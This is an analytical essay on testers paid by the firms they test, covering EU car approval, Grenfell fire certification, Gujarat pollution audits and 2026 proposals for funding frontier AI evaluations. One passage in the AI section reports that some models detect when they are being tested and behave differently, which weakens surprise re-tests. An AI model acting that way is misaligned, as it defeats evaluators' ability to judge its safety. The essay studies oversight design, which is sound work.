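European law makes tester shopping possible. A carmaker may apply for approval of a vehicle type in only one EU country, but it can choose which one, and an ordinary approval is valid in all of them. Authorities that charge fees therefore have a reason to be quick and accommodating. But a company may have innocent reasons for its choice. Tesla had its European headquarters in Amsterdam and already knew RDW, which approved its Autopilot system for all of Europe in 2015. Swedish officials later said that this approval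 had relied on a legal loophole.

The diesel emissions scandal showed how badly this system could fail. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test and reduced emissions during it, and European authorities approved the cars. Researchers at West Virginia University, whose work Volkswagen was not funding, helped to expose the cheating by measuring emissions on American roads.

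Under the old rules, the authority that had approved a car was generally the only one that could withdraw the approval, even if tests in another country found a fault. Under a new regulation that has applied since September 2020, the European Commission can test cars already on the market, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before, and must keep the staff who approve vehicles separate from those who check them on the market.

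These changes raise q, the chance that somebody discovers a lenient approval. They do less to raise L, the tester's loss if that happens, because carmakers pay the fines, not the authorities that approved their cars. Carmakers can also still choose where to apply. A central body could prevent this by assigning each application to a national authority, but some of the benefit of an authority's long experience with a company's technology would be lost.

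New technology that doesn't fit the existing rules faces an extra check. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) describes the procedure Tesla is using. One country grants a provisional approval, valid only on its own territory, and other countries may recognise it or wait. A committee of all member states then votes on whether to extend the approval to the whole EU. At least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, must vote in favour. If they do, the Commission must start changing the general rules to match, so a decision about one company's product could set the standard for its competitors.

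This vote limits what a company can gain by finding one lenient authority, but only if the other countries examine the evidence themselves. They are relying heavily on the Dutch research, according to the Reuters investigation, and seven had already granted their own approvals by October. But Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) found marked doubts in some other regulators' emails, and Finland's Traficom (2026) began assessing the system's safety in Finnish conditions.

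The committee could vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed Tesla must first make further safety changes. The committee meets in private, and ETSC wants a public discussion first. The member states could also ask another authority to repeat a sample of the Dutch tests, on roads and dates that Tesla did not know in advance, which would provide better evidence of RDW's strictness than emails.

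### Military ranges and a separate judge

The US Defense Department separates its test ranges from the office that judges the results. Its ranges, such as White Sands in New Mexico, rent time to companies, which must pay at least the direct costs of their tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post that Congress created in 1983, must also assess the department's own major weapons. The director approves plans for testing them in realistic conditions and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. The director's office earns nothing from the ranges' customers.

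| Body | Who pays | What it produces | Who gives the safety verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendleton range | City, state and customers | Flying time and data | The FAA |
| American Center for Mobility | State, sponsors and customers | Track time and data | The carmaker, which certifies its own vehicles |
| RDW | Carmakers and motorists | Tests and approvals | RDW, with a vote by other EU countries on some new technology |
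| US military ranges | Defense Department and outside users | Range time and data | For major weapons, a separate test office advises the department |

A test range can safely be friendly to its customers if someone else interprets the data. RDW could move partway towards this model by having one team run and bill for the tests and another, which never discusses money with the manufacturer, decide on approval. Both teams would still belong to an organisation that depends on fees, and the approval team would have to understand the tests well enough to notice what the testing team had left out.

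The Pentagon's test office was separate from its customers, but its own department could still cut its resources. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office was then overseeing more than 200 weapons programmes, an average of more than four for each remaining member of staff.

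## Fire testing and building control before the Grenfell Tower fire

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of council flats in west London, killed 72 people. A refurbishment finished the year before had covered the outside walls with combustible foam insulation and, over it, aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) investigated how these products had got past so many checks. Most of the organisations that carried out those checks had begun as public services, but by the time of the refurbishment they had to compete for customers.

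### Three checks and who paid for them

The Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran fire tests, was a state laboratory until the government sold it in 1997. It now belongs to a charitable trust. After the sale, it continued to advise the government on fire safety under contract, while manufacturers paid it to test their products. It also published BR 135, which sets the criteria for passing a large-scale fire test of an external wall. BRE had no shareholders to pay, but it needed the manufacturers' money to keep its staff and laboratories.

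Certification bodies read the test results and certified that a product met particular standards or rules. The government had set up one of them, the British Board of Agrément (BBA), in the 1960s. Another was Local Authority Building Control (LABC), the membership organisation of the councils' own building inspectors. Manufacturers paid for the certificates and showed them to customers as independent assurance. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool" by the time of the refurbishment.

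Building control checks building work against the regulations. Councils had a near monopoly on this until the Building Act 1984 let private inspectors compete with them. According to Building Control Independent Panel (2026), a review the government commissioned after the inquiry, the National House Building Council (NHBC) became the first private inspector in 1986, and others joined after a register opened in 1997. The developer chose the inspector and paid the fee.

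### One insulation board's route to the tower

The insulation manufacturer Celotex sold a foam board called FR5000. Government guidance required insulation on buildings taller than 18 metres to be "of limited combustibility", which FR5000 was not. The only alternative in the guidance was BS 8414, a fire test of a complete section of wall. The company paying for the test supplies the materials and arranges for workers to install them on the laboratory's rig. The laboratory then lights a large fire at the base and measures how the heat spreads upwards. If the results meet the BR 135 criteria, builders may use that particular wall, but not the same insulation in a different wall.

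In 2008 Celotex rejected a product for tall buildings because testing cost too much. By 2011 it knew it was losing sales, and it later calculated that it had missed the chance to sell 70,000 square metres of insulation in about six months. It gave the project to Jonathan Roper, a business graduate who had joined straight from university and had no scientific training. Success was worth 20 per cent of Roper's potential bonus, although the inquiry did not think the bonus was the main motive.

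Roper asked a firm of fire consultants to help design a wall with the best chance of passing. A cladding company told him that two tests of insulation made by Celotex's rival Kingspan had failed, and that aluminium panels melted and let fire into the cavity behind them. Kingspan's successful test had used cement particle board in place of a typical cladding panel. By October 2013 Roper and a colleague knew that FR5000 would probably fail behind aluminium panels, the kind later fitted to Grenfell Tower.

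BRE also advised Celotex. Tony Baker, who co-wrote the third edition of BR 135, met a Celotex manager in December 2012. In May 2013 Baker recommended a version of the test and added that a classification would probably help Celotex commercially. That October another BRE employee told Roper that an "assessment report" could extend a result to other walls, and called this "fairly standard practice". A laboratory can properly explain which test applies to a product, but BRE was advising a customer on how to get a classification that BRE would award. The EU's AI Act tries to prevent this conflict by barring notified bodies from consultancy.

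Celotex's first test wall failed its fire test in February 2014. A second wall passed in May, with fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards hidden behind the cladding at critical points. BRE's test report did not mention these boards. The inquiry concluded that Celotex had set out to mislead the market and that BRE had been complicit.

Celotex renamed the board RS5000 and sold it as suitable for buildings taller than 18 metres. LABC gave it a certificate without taking basic steps to check that the wording was accurate. The contractors at Grenfell then put it behind polyethylene-cored panels, a combination the test had not covered. The council's inspectors issued a completion certificate in July 2016.

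The panels did more than the insulation to spread the fire, and they also had a certificate, which the BBA had issued in January 2008 to their manufacturer, Arconic. In April 2014 Arconic sent a copy to the cladding contractor to support the panels' use on Grenfell Tower. Arconic had tested the panels in the folded form later used there and obtained very poor results, but it did not give these results to the BBA. In 2006 Arconic's UK sales representative had warned colleagues that they were supplying customers with fire certificates for a different product.

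### Findings and replies

The inquiry attributed some of BRE's failures to "a desire to accommodate existing customers" and to keep its standing in the industry, at the expense of rigour and public safety. It similarly criticised the BBA for failing to manage the conflict between attracting customers and examining their products strictly. It found that LABC had also been too willing to accommodate manufacturers. NHBC, which did not inspect Grenfell Tower, had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely they used combustible insulation on tall buildings.

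These bodies did not accept all the blame. BRE's staff denied knowing about the magnesium oxide boards, and BRE maintained that Celotex had concealed them. The BBA argued that Arconic had withheld the results it needed. The inquiry agreed, but still found the BBA incompetent. Kensington and Chelsea council, which owned the tower, admitted that its inspectors should not have issued the completion certificate.

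Celotex replied that the wall described in its marketing had met the safety criteria in later independent tests. If so, the product might have passed an honest test in that wall. But nobody who read the incomplete report in 2014 could have known this, and the later tests did not cover the wall at Grenfell.

The criminal case is unresolved. The police have asked prosecutors to consider charges against 54 people and 20 organisations, according to Scottish Construction Now's *Police submit Grenfell investigation file to Crown Prosecution Service*. The organisations include the council and the housing ministry, as Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) reports. The ministry is also in charge of reforming the system.

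### How far commercial pressure explains the failures

Grenfell provides unusually good evidence of how a manufacturer can influence a tester. Investigators rarely see a company's lost-sales figures, its notes on which walls might pass and its correspondence with the laboratory. Here, the figures show the commercial motive, the notes show the search for an easy test, and the correspondence shows the laboratory's help. The documents also show that a lenient tester can leave details out of a report as well as skip awkward tests. BRE ran the test, but its report omitted the boards that helped the wall to pass.

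The inquiry criticised BRE's work on outside walls from 1991 onwards, and the state owned BRE for the first six of those years, so the sale of the laboratory does not fully explain the failings. A public client could also suppress unfavourable results. In 2001 BRE tested panels with a polyethylene core for the government, and they burned violently, but the government did not publish the result or tighten its guidance.

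Manufacturers also deceived certifiers. Celotex tested its boards' insulation many times a day and declared only the best figure. An internal memo from 2009 describes managing the data to "avoid an auditor finding evidence" of this to keep it from the auditor, the BBA. In 2012 Celotex changed an ingredient of FR5000 without telling the BBA, which had expressly asked to be told about such changes. Either trick could also have fooled a tester funded entirely by taxes. To prevent such deception, testers need to choose their own samples, inspect the test wall during construction and have the right to see every earlier result.

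The council owned Grenfell Tower, so its inspectors had no private developer to please. The panel treats it as a conflict of interest in itself when a council leads a large project and also has to enforce the rules on that project. But the inspectors' mistakes may have come more from workload and limited knowledge of cladding than from any wish to protect their employer.

The case shows convincingly that commercial pressure can corrupt a safety test. The inquiry examined products connected with one disaster, so its findings cannot show how often BRE or the certificate bodies gave in to pressure from customers. Estimating that would require comparing a random sample of old test reports with the laboratory's photographs and records. The case also offers no comparison with a similar country that kept its laboratory public.

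### A regulator that will not certify products

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator, which would take over functions spread across several bodies. The regulator would also test products, assess whether they met the rules and issue certificates. The inquiry expected these certificates to become "pre-eminent in the market". Manufacturers would have to give the regulator a product's full testing history.

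The UK government replied on 26 February 2025 in its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025). It agreed to create the regulator but refused to let it test or certify products, because this would create "a new conflict of interest". Inside Housing's *Government to introduce new single construction regulator as part of final Grenfell* explains that the regulator would otherwise both test products and judge whether the testing was good enough. Private companies will therefore continue to test and certify products. The Construction Index's *Rayner rejects Grenfell Inquiry's certification recommendation* objects that the regulator would "merely police" the existing commercial system.

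The government's worry is reasonable. A regulator that had certified a dangerous board would have to admit its own mistake in order to withdraw it. However, leaving certification with companies that manufacturers choose and pay keeps the conflict that the inquiry had just documented. A third possibility is a public laboratory separate from the regulator and funded by a levy on the whole industry:

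| Who certifies | Main reason to be lenient | Who could catch a bad certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed private bodies, as the government plans | A manufacturer can take its business elsewhere | The regulator, which did not issue it |
| The single regulator, as the inquiry proposed | Reluctance to admit an earlier mistake | Courts, Parliament and outside researchers |
| A separate public laboratory funded by a levy | Pressure from the industry as a whole over the levy | The regulator, which did not issue it |

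The regulator's conflict would arise mainly when a certificate turned out to be wrong, whereas a private certifier has a reason to please the customer on every job. The separate laboratory would avoid both problems, but it would cost money to build and need to recruit many of its experts from the companies that do the work now.

The government has also accepted a similar conflict elsewhere. Since the Building Safety Act 2022, a public Building Safety Regulator has decided whether work on tall residential buildings and other higher-risk buildings meets the rules. It also oversees the rest of the building control system. The panel saw a potential conflict between these two roles and suggested that the government consider moving the decisions to a separate national body. The new construction regulator will develop from the Building Safety Regulator.

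The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) sets out the alternative for products, in which certifiers would need a licence from the regulator and would have to follow a statutory code. In the inequality for when leniency is profitable, the licence would raise L, because a dishonest certifier could lose its whole business, and closer supervision would raise q. Neither would change p, because manufacturers could still choose a more lenient certifier, much as carmakers can choose among European approval authorities.

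The government's disclosure plans also have a gap, because they would require manufacturers to publish only the test results they rely on when they sell a product. Celotex did not rely on its failed test of February 2014, so this duty alone would not have revealed it. The regulator could demand other results, but it would first have to suspect they existed. The inquiry's proposal would have avoided this problem by making manufacturers hand over the full test history.

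Most of this still needs legislation. The government published its detailed plans for construction products in February 2026 and finished consulting on them in May. In July it confirmed that it would bring forward a bill to create the single regulator.

### Who may choose the building inspector

The inquiry found that private inspectors' need to win and keep clients conflicted with their role as "guardians of the public interest", and that competition had given councils a similar conflict. It asked the government to appoint a panel to decide whether people with a commercial interest should carry out building control, but did not propose a remedy itself.

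Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had reviewed the building regulations after the fire, chaired the panel. It found that England had nearly 250 council services and about 80 private firms, and concluded that both faced pressure from clients to inspect less thoroughly and avoid enforcement. Competition can push fees below the cost of a proper inspection. The panel heard of houses and extensions that inspectors visited only once they were finished, when structural defects were no longer visible. The government had made this easier in 2012 and 2013 by removing several stages at which builders had to notify the council.

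A private inspector who finds a serious breach has a further reason to hesitate, because the firm must hand the job back to the council and lose its client. Only councils can issue the formal notices that order a builder to comply or stop work. The panel heard that some firms delay the handover to protect the relationship. Councils have different financial problems, because rules from 2010 limit the costs they can recover through fees, and many spend the income on other services.

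The Building Control Independent Panel recommended that developers eventually lose the right to choose their inspector. Fewer, larger public bodies, independent of councils, would assign the work according to risk and the inspectors' competence and capacity. During a transition, developers could state a preference, but the public body would decide. Private firms could still carry out inspections. Councils' own projects would go through the same process, so the system would address both the conflict at Grenfell and the one over fees.

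There is a good case for moving slowly. England has a shortage of experienced inspectors and a government target of 1.5 million new homes, and the panel warned against destabilising a system already under strain. Private firms also supply skills that many councils have lost. Assigning inspectors centrally would not increase their number, and a developer who cannot change inspector has less protection against a slow or incompetent one. But Parliament has already ended developers' choice of inspector for higher-risk buildings, where a mistake could kill the most people.

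The government has not decided whether to stop developers choosing and paying their inspectors for other buildings. On 20 May 2026 the junior housing minister Samantha Dixon accepted the panel's "direction of travel" (Dixon (2026)), but in its *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026) the UK government promised only further analysis and, where necessary, consultation. *Building Control Independent Panel* (2026), a copy of the response published by the private inspection firm Socotec, shows that ministers also accepted the principle that regulatory decisions "must be insulated from commercial incentives". It is hard to see how they can apply that principle fully while the practice continues.

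Ministers have put £55 million over three years into training and recruiting inspectors, and plan to let councils recover more of their costs. This should reduce the pressure to cut corners but not remove its cause. LABC (2026), which represents the council inspectors, welcomed the panel's view that the system had let good staff down. In an answer on 20 October, the government still promised a full response only "in due course" (UK Parliament, *Sewers*, 2026).

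The September progress report lists the inquiry's recommendations on building control as complete, because the inquiry had asked only for a panel, which has reported. The government has promised to carry out all of the inquiry's recommendations by the end of 2029, but that deadline does not cover the panel's proposal to end developers' choice of building control body.

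## Experiments on who pays the tester and whether the result is believed

The records from drug review, aircraft certification and the Grenfell refurbishment, where manufacturers paid the laboratory, show how checkers behaved but not how they would have behaved if someone else had paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment on this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They changed how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of the factories in their study and left the rest alone.

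### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 a court order has required many of Gujarat's most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the normal system, each factory in the study chose and paid a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its licence.

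Judging by the prices, many auditors were not doing the work. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), which would hardly have covered taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

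- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each factory, which had to accept the choice.
- A central pool: the auditor's pay came from a fund raised for the study, not from the factory.
- A fixed fee: every audit paid 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Repeat measurements: staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random fifth of the readings again, typically about ten days later.

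In the second year the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of that year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at some factories under the old system. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges found in both groups. For particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. An auditor who wanted to pass a factory without attracting attention would report a figure a little below that. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit:

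| System | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Some readings just under the limit were accurate, but the gap between the two columns, 54 percentage points under the old system and 25 under the new one, gives a rough idea of how many were false. If the auditors' readings had clustered there because factories aimed to finish just inside the limit to save money, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. Instead, the colleges found 59 per cent of the old-system plants over the particulate limit, whereas the auditors had reported 7 per cent.

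Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut this by 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

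Factories in the new-system group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that several of the economists belong to, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits the way the regulator used its powers, which gave only very dirty factories much to fear from an honest report. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit.

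The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including those plants' earlier violations, so the larger, uncapped estimate may well be right.

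### Why the package is hard to take apart

Every factory under the new system got all the changes at once, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole package but not of each part. Separating the parts would have required a different group of factories for each one, and 473 factories were too few for that. Some parts would probably have failed alone. With a fixed fee but no random assignment, factories could still have looked for a lenient auditor. With random assignment but no repeat measurements, auditors could still have taken bribes or skipped the visit.

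Two weaker pieces of evidence help a little. Reported pollution at new-system factories had been falling slowly during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. The timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, though something else could have changed at the same moment. Auditors also reported more accurately on old-system factories after the colleges had recently checked their work, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

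Both effects depend on somebody repeating the measurements. A government that changed who paid the testers but never checked their work would therefore omit the part of the reform with the best separate evidence. Checks need not be frequent to deter an auditor who cheats habitually. If each factory had an independent one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who invented readings at ten factories would face an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them would be revisited.

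Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. Two years may also be too short to show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors they checked.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the court that had created the audit scheme had to agree, and the changes took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither the factories nor officials can choose them. Factories pay for their own audits again, but at a fixed price.

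The regulator did not carry the repeat measurements over from the experiment into policy. 3ie, which supported the study, reports in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still only reading through the audit reports. A former official said the regulator had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspects that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, held the checks back.

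The regulator was still allotting auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020). But random assignment did not make the scheme work well. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a May 2022 report by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, examined audits of 26 industrial sites from 2017 to 2019 and found that some of the air pollution data did not match the regulator's own inspections or the readings from continuous monitors. The public could not see the audit reports, and most of them did not calculate a site's total emissions. The Comptroller and Auditor General concluded that these two gaps defeated the scheme's purpose.

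This does not prove that auditors had resumed inventing figures. Mismatched data can have innocent causes. The 26 sites also included power stations and refineries, whereas the experiment had covered small and medium-sized plants. Only another round of surprise measurements could show how much of the original improvement lasted. The regulator would struggle to do this, because the state abolished 223 of its posts in 2018 while the number of sites it supervised was growing.

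India has since extended random assignment of auditors to the whole country, at least on paper, under rules issued in August 2025 by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025). The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They also allow auditors to take on work "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. This may do little harm if it covers only voluntary audits, but it would bring back the old conflict of interest if it covers compulsory ones. The rules do allow for checks, since government inspectors keep their powers and their findings prevail over an auditor's when the two disagree. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for leaving gaps in transparency and in who has authority over what.

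### Competition among vehicle inspectors

Evidence from vehicle inspection is relevant to one part of the Gujarat package, the customer's freedom to choose a testing facility. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State, most of them garages that also did repairs. The state restricted what facilities could charge for a test, so they had little room to compete on price, but they could compete by passing cars that should have failed. A grateful driver might then bring them repair and servicing work for years.

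Garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Each extra competitor, up to about the sixth, made garages more lenient, but by less each time. Competition had a stronger effect on new garages, which had few regular customers, than on established ones, and a weaker effect on garages whose customers were unlikely to leave.

The researchers did not assign competitors at random, so cars in areas with many garages might simply have been cleaner. But New York used two kinds of test. For cars built before 1996, garages measured the exhaust, and a dishonest mechanic could connect a cleaner car instead. From 2004, they tested newer cars with a computer check that took its data from the vehicle's own electronics. Competition increased leniency most where results were easiest to manipulate, which differences in the cars would not readily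 explain.

The fixed fee alone probably did not produce the improvement in Gujarat. New York's garages could not charge more for a pass, yet competition still made them lenient because customers could choose which garage to use.

More recent work from Chile supports taking away drivers' choice of inspector. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) concludes that vehicle inspectors began to misreport as soon as they had a competitor. Giving each local market to a single inspection company reduced approval rates and led to large, lasting cuts in emissions, without making the service worse. Companies could still compete to win each market. Drivers could then no longer turn to a more lenient inspector, though a company with a local monopoly has to please whoever awards the contract.

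### Whether readers believe the result

Even a tester that resists this pressure may not be believed. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) measured how much the source of money affects belief when the evidence stays the same. They asked 269 specialists in internal medicine to read short summaries of trials of three fictional drugs. They randomly varied the quality of each trial, such as its size and whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, and the statement about who had paid for it.

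The doctors recognised good methods and trusted the better trials more. But when a drug company had paid for a trial, they rated the same methods as less rigorous, had less confidence in the result and were less willing to prescribe the drug, whether the trial was good or bad. According to NEJM Clinician, they had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency.

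The doctors may have exaggerated their scepticism because, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) explains, they knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures. It is also easier to say one would hesitate to prescribe an imaginary drug than to refuse a real one to a patient. Still, the experiment is good evidence that company funding can reduce the influence of an honestly conducted study.

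The experiment measured doctors' beliefs about imaginary drugs, which have no true effects, so it cannot show whether the doctors were right to be suspicious. The best evidence on results comes from a review for Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, brought together research comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The review covered 75 papers, according to TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for openness in clinical trials. Company-sponsored studies more often favoured the sponsor's product.

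The Cochrane version of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* points out that the usual checklists for spotting a biased trial could not explain the difference. Such checklists can easily miss some of the ways a sponsor influences results. A sponsor can choose a comparison that is likely to favor its product, such as testing a new painkiller against a low dose of an old one, and it can publish only its successes. Every published number may still be accurate. Celotex did something similar when it looked for a wall that would pass the fire test.

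Part of the difference may come from how companies choose drugs rather than from bias. They drop many drugs that do badly early on, before expensive trials, so their later trials should succeed more often than average even if everyone involved is honest. The review compared existing studies whose sponsors had not been assigned at random, so it cannot separate the effect of good selection from that of biased research.

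Together, the two pieces of research suggest that doctors are right to be wary of company-funded trials in general but cannot tell from the funding alone which trials deserve that wariness. This limits what disclosure can achieve. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes, requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. A reader who learns that a developer paid for a safety test has reason to doubt the result but cannot know how much to discount it, so a careful tester may lose as much trust as a careless one. Publishing the test plan in advance and letting someone else repeat part of the work would better help readers distinguish careful testers from careless ones.

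A limited search found no study since 2025 that tests whether funding changes the results of AI evaluations or people's trust in them. The closest is *Audit Cards* (2025), which interviewed people who work with AI evaluations and asked how much their trust depended on who had paid, but interviews can only record opinions. Researchers could test trust cheaply by sending hospital managers the same report on a stroke-detection program, telling some that the developer had paid for the report and others that the government had, and asking whether they would buy the program. Testing whether funding changes results would be much harder, because developers would have to accept testers they had not chosen.

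### How far the findings carry over to AI

Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. Voluntary AI tests carry no such threat, and developers can decline them. Even in Gujarat, where skipping a required audit was illegal, about three in ten factories filed none in a given year, though some argued that the rule did not apply to them.

Frontier AI systems also take longer to understand than the emissions from a boiler chimney. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor must invest a lot in understanding a client. Longer assignments seem sensible for testing AI developers too, but they would give the tester more time to grow close to the company. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, and a separate group of colleges that never audited the factories in the study and so had no customers among them. Few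 countries have enough specialists in frontier AI to fill both roles.

A surprise visit could catch a factory that ran its filters only on audit days. Surprise tests are harder to run on AI models, because some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes limiting the safety claims based on such tests and keeping parts of the tests hidden, but predicts a continuing "cat-and-mouse dynamic". If a model detects both the original test and the repeat, the results will agree and both may be misleading. The repeat would then show that the tester had reported honestly without showing that the model was safe.

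The greatest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI tests is in what counts as a correct result. In Gujarat, the law set the pollution limit, and taking and analysing the samples for a whole year's audit cost about 20,000 rupees ($400). Some AI tests have a standard almost as clear. A second laboratory can run the stroke program on scans from patients whose diagnosis is already known and count how many strokes it misses. But the result of testing whether a chatbot gives novices real help in making a pathogen depends on which novices take part, how long they have and what the testers count as help. Two honest laboratories could disagree, so paying testers for accuracy would mean rewarding agreement with whichever laboratory did the checking. An authority could still check the parts that have a definite answer, such as whether the tester ran every test it had planned and scored the answers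 by its own published rules.

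## Industry-funded designs for testing frontier AI

Gujarat's auditors reported more honestly once factories no longer chose or paid them and others repeated some of their measurements. Several proposals from 2026 would make similar changes to frontier AI testing, mostly with developers' money. They differ on who pays, who picks the tester, who can withdraw funding, who may publish the results, and who acts if a model fails.

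### A watchdog modelled on FINRA

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Within days the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*.

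The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes Hassabis's proposal. Developers would submit each model up to 30 days before its release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. The industry would pay for the staff and computing power. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

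In the voluntary phase, any developer could withdraw its money and its models. The body would therefore depend most on developers' goodwill while it was writing its first tests, and lenient tests could stay in use after that phase ended. Once the scheme became compulsory, no developer could leave, but developers could still bargain together over the budget, as drug companies do with the FDA.

The Council's three authors, who include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, compare industry funding to the funding of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the ratings proved far too generous. FINRA tries to prevent this by having more public members than industry members on its board, but public members can develop conflicts of their own. The authors would therefore have companies pay for shared testing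 equipment and only neutral funders pay for the standards that define a safe model. This seems sensible, because a company may gain a lot of influence over the results by helping to pay for the standards, but gains little by helping to pay for a computing cluster.

Supporters reply that the companies have the money and much of the expertise, and that the government's own interventions have been erratic. The June order led Anthropic to disable two models, and officials had also asked OpenAI to change a model before its release. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A permanent body with published rules would be more predictable for developers and harder for officials to use against a company they disliked.

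The plan now looks shelved. When news of it broke in July, the President had not reviewed it and nobody had settled who would pay. In September the administration chose the voluntary White House accord instead. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation for the major developers. The accord leaves open the option of writing its steps into law later.

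Under the accord, each company is to find its own external auditor, and a committee of the company's board will read the auditor's reports. The President wanted about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*) and said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a strong motive to expose each other's failings, but they would need the audit results to do so, and the accord does not require companies to publish them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, still considers the accord a positive step in many ways, and it could begin before Congress acts.

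### A clearinghouse that companies may join

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, oversee their work and assign them to developers. Developers that joined would pay a fee to support the system but could no longer hire the most lenient auditor.

Suppose six developers each pay $10 million a year into the scheme, and ten audit firms share the $60 million equally. One firm writes a harsh report, and the developer it audited leaves. If the developer had hired the firm directly, the firm would have lost $10 million. Under the scheme it loses $1 million because all ten firms share the loss, so it has much less reason to be lenient. But the clearinghouse loses a sixth of its income, and its managers choose who audits the remaining five developers. They may start to avoid the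 firm that wrote the harsh report.

A scheme that companies can leave works better if they lose something by leaving. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, particularly for health and defence. A developer that left the clearinghouse might then lose public contracts. The main argument for starting with voluntary fees is that Congress may be more willing to create the clearinghouse than to impose a new charge.

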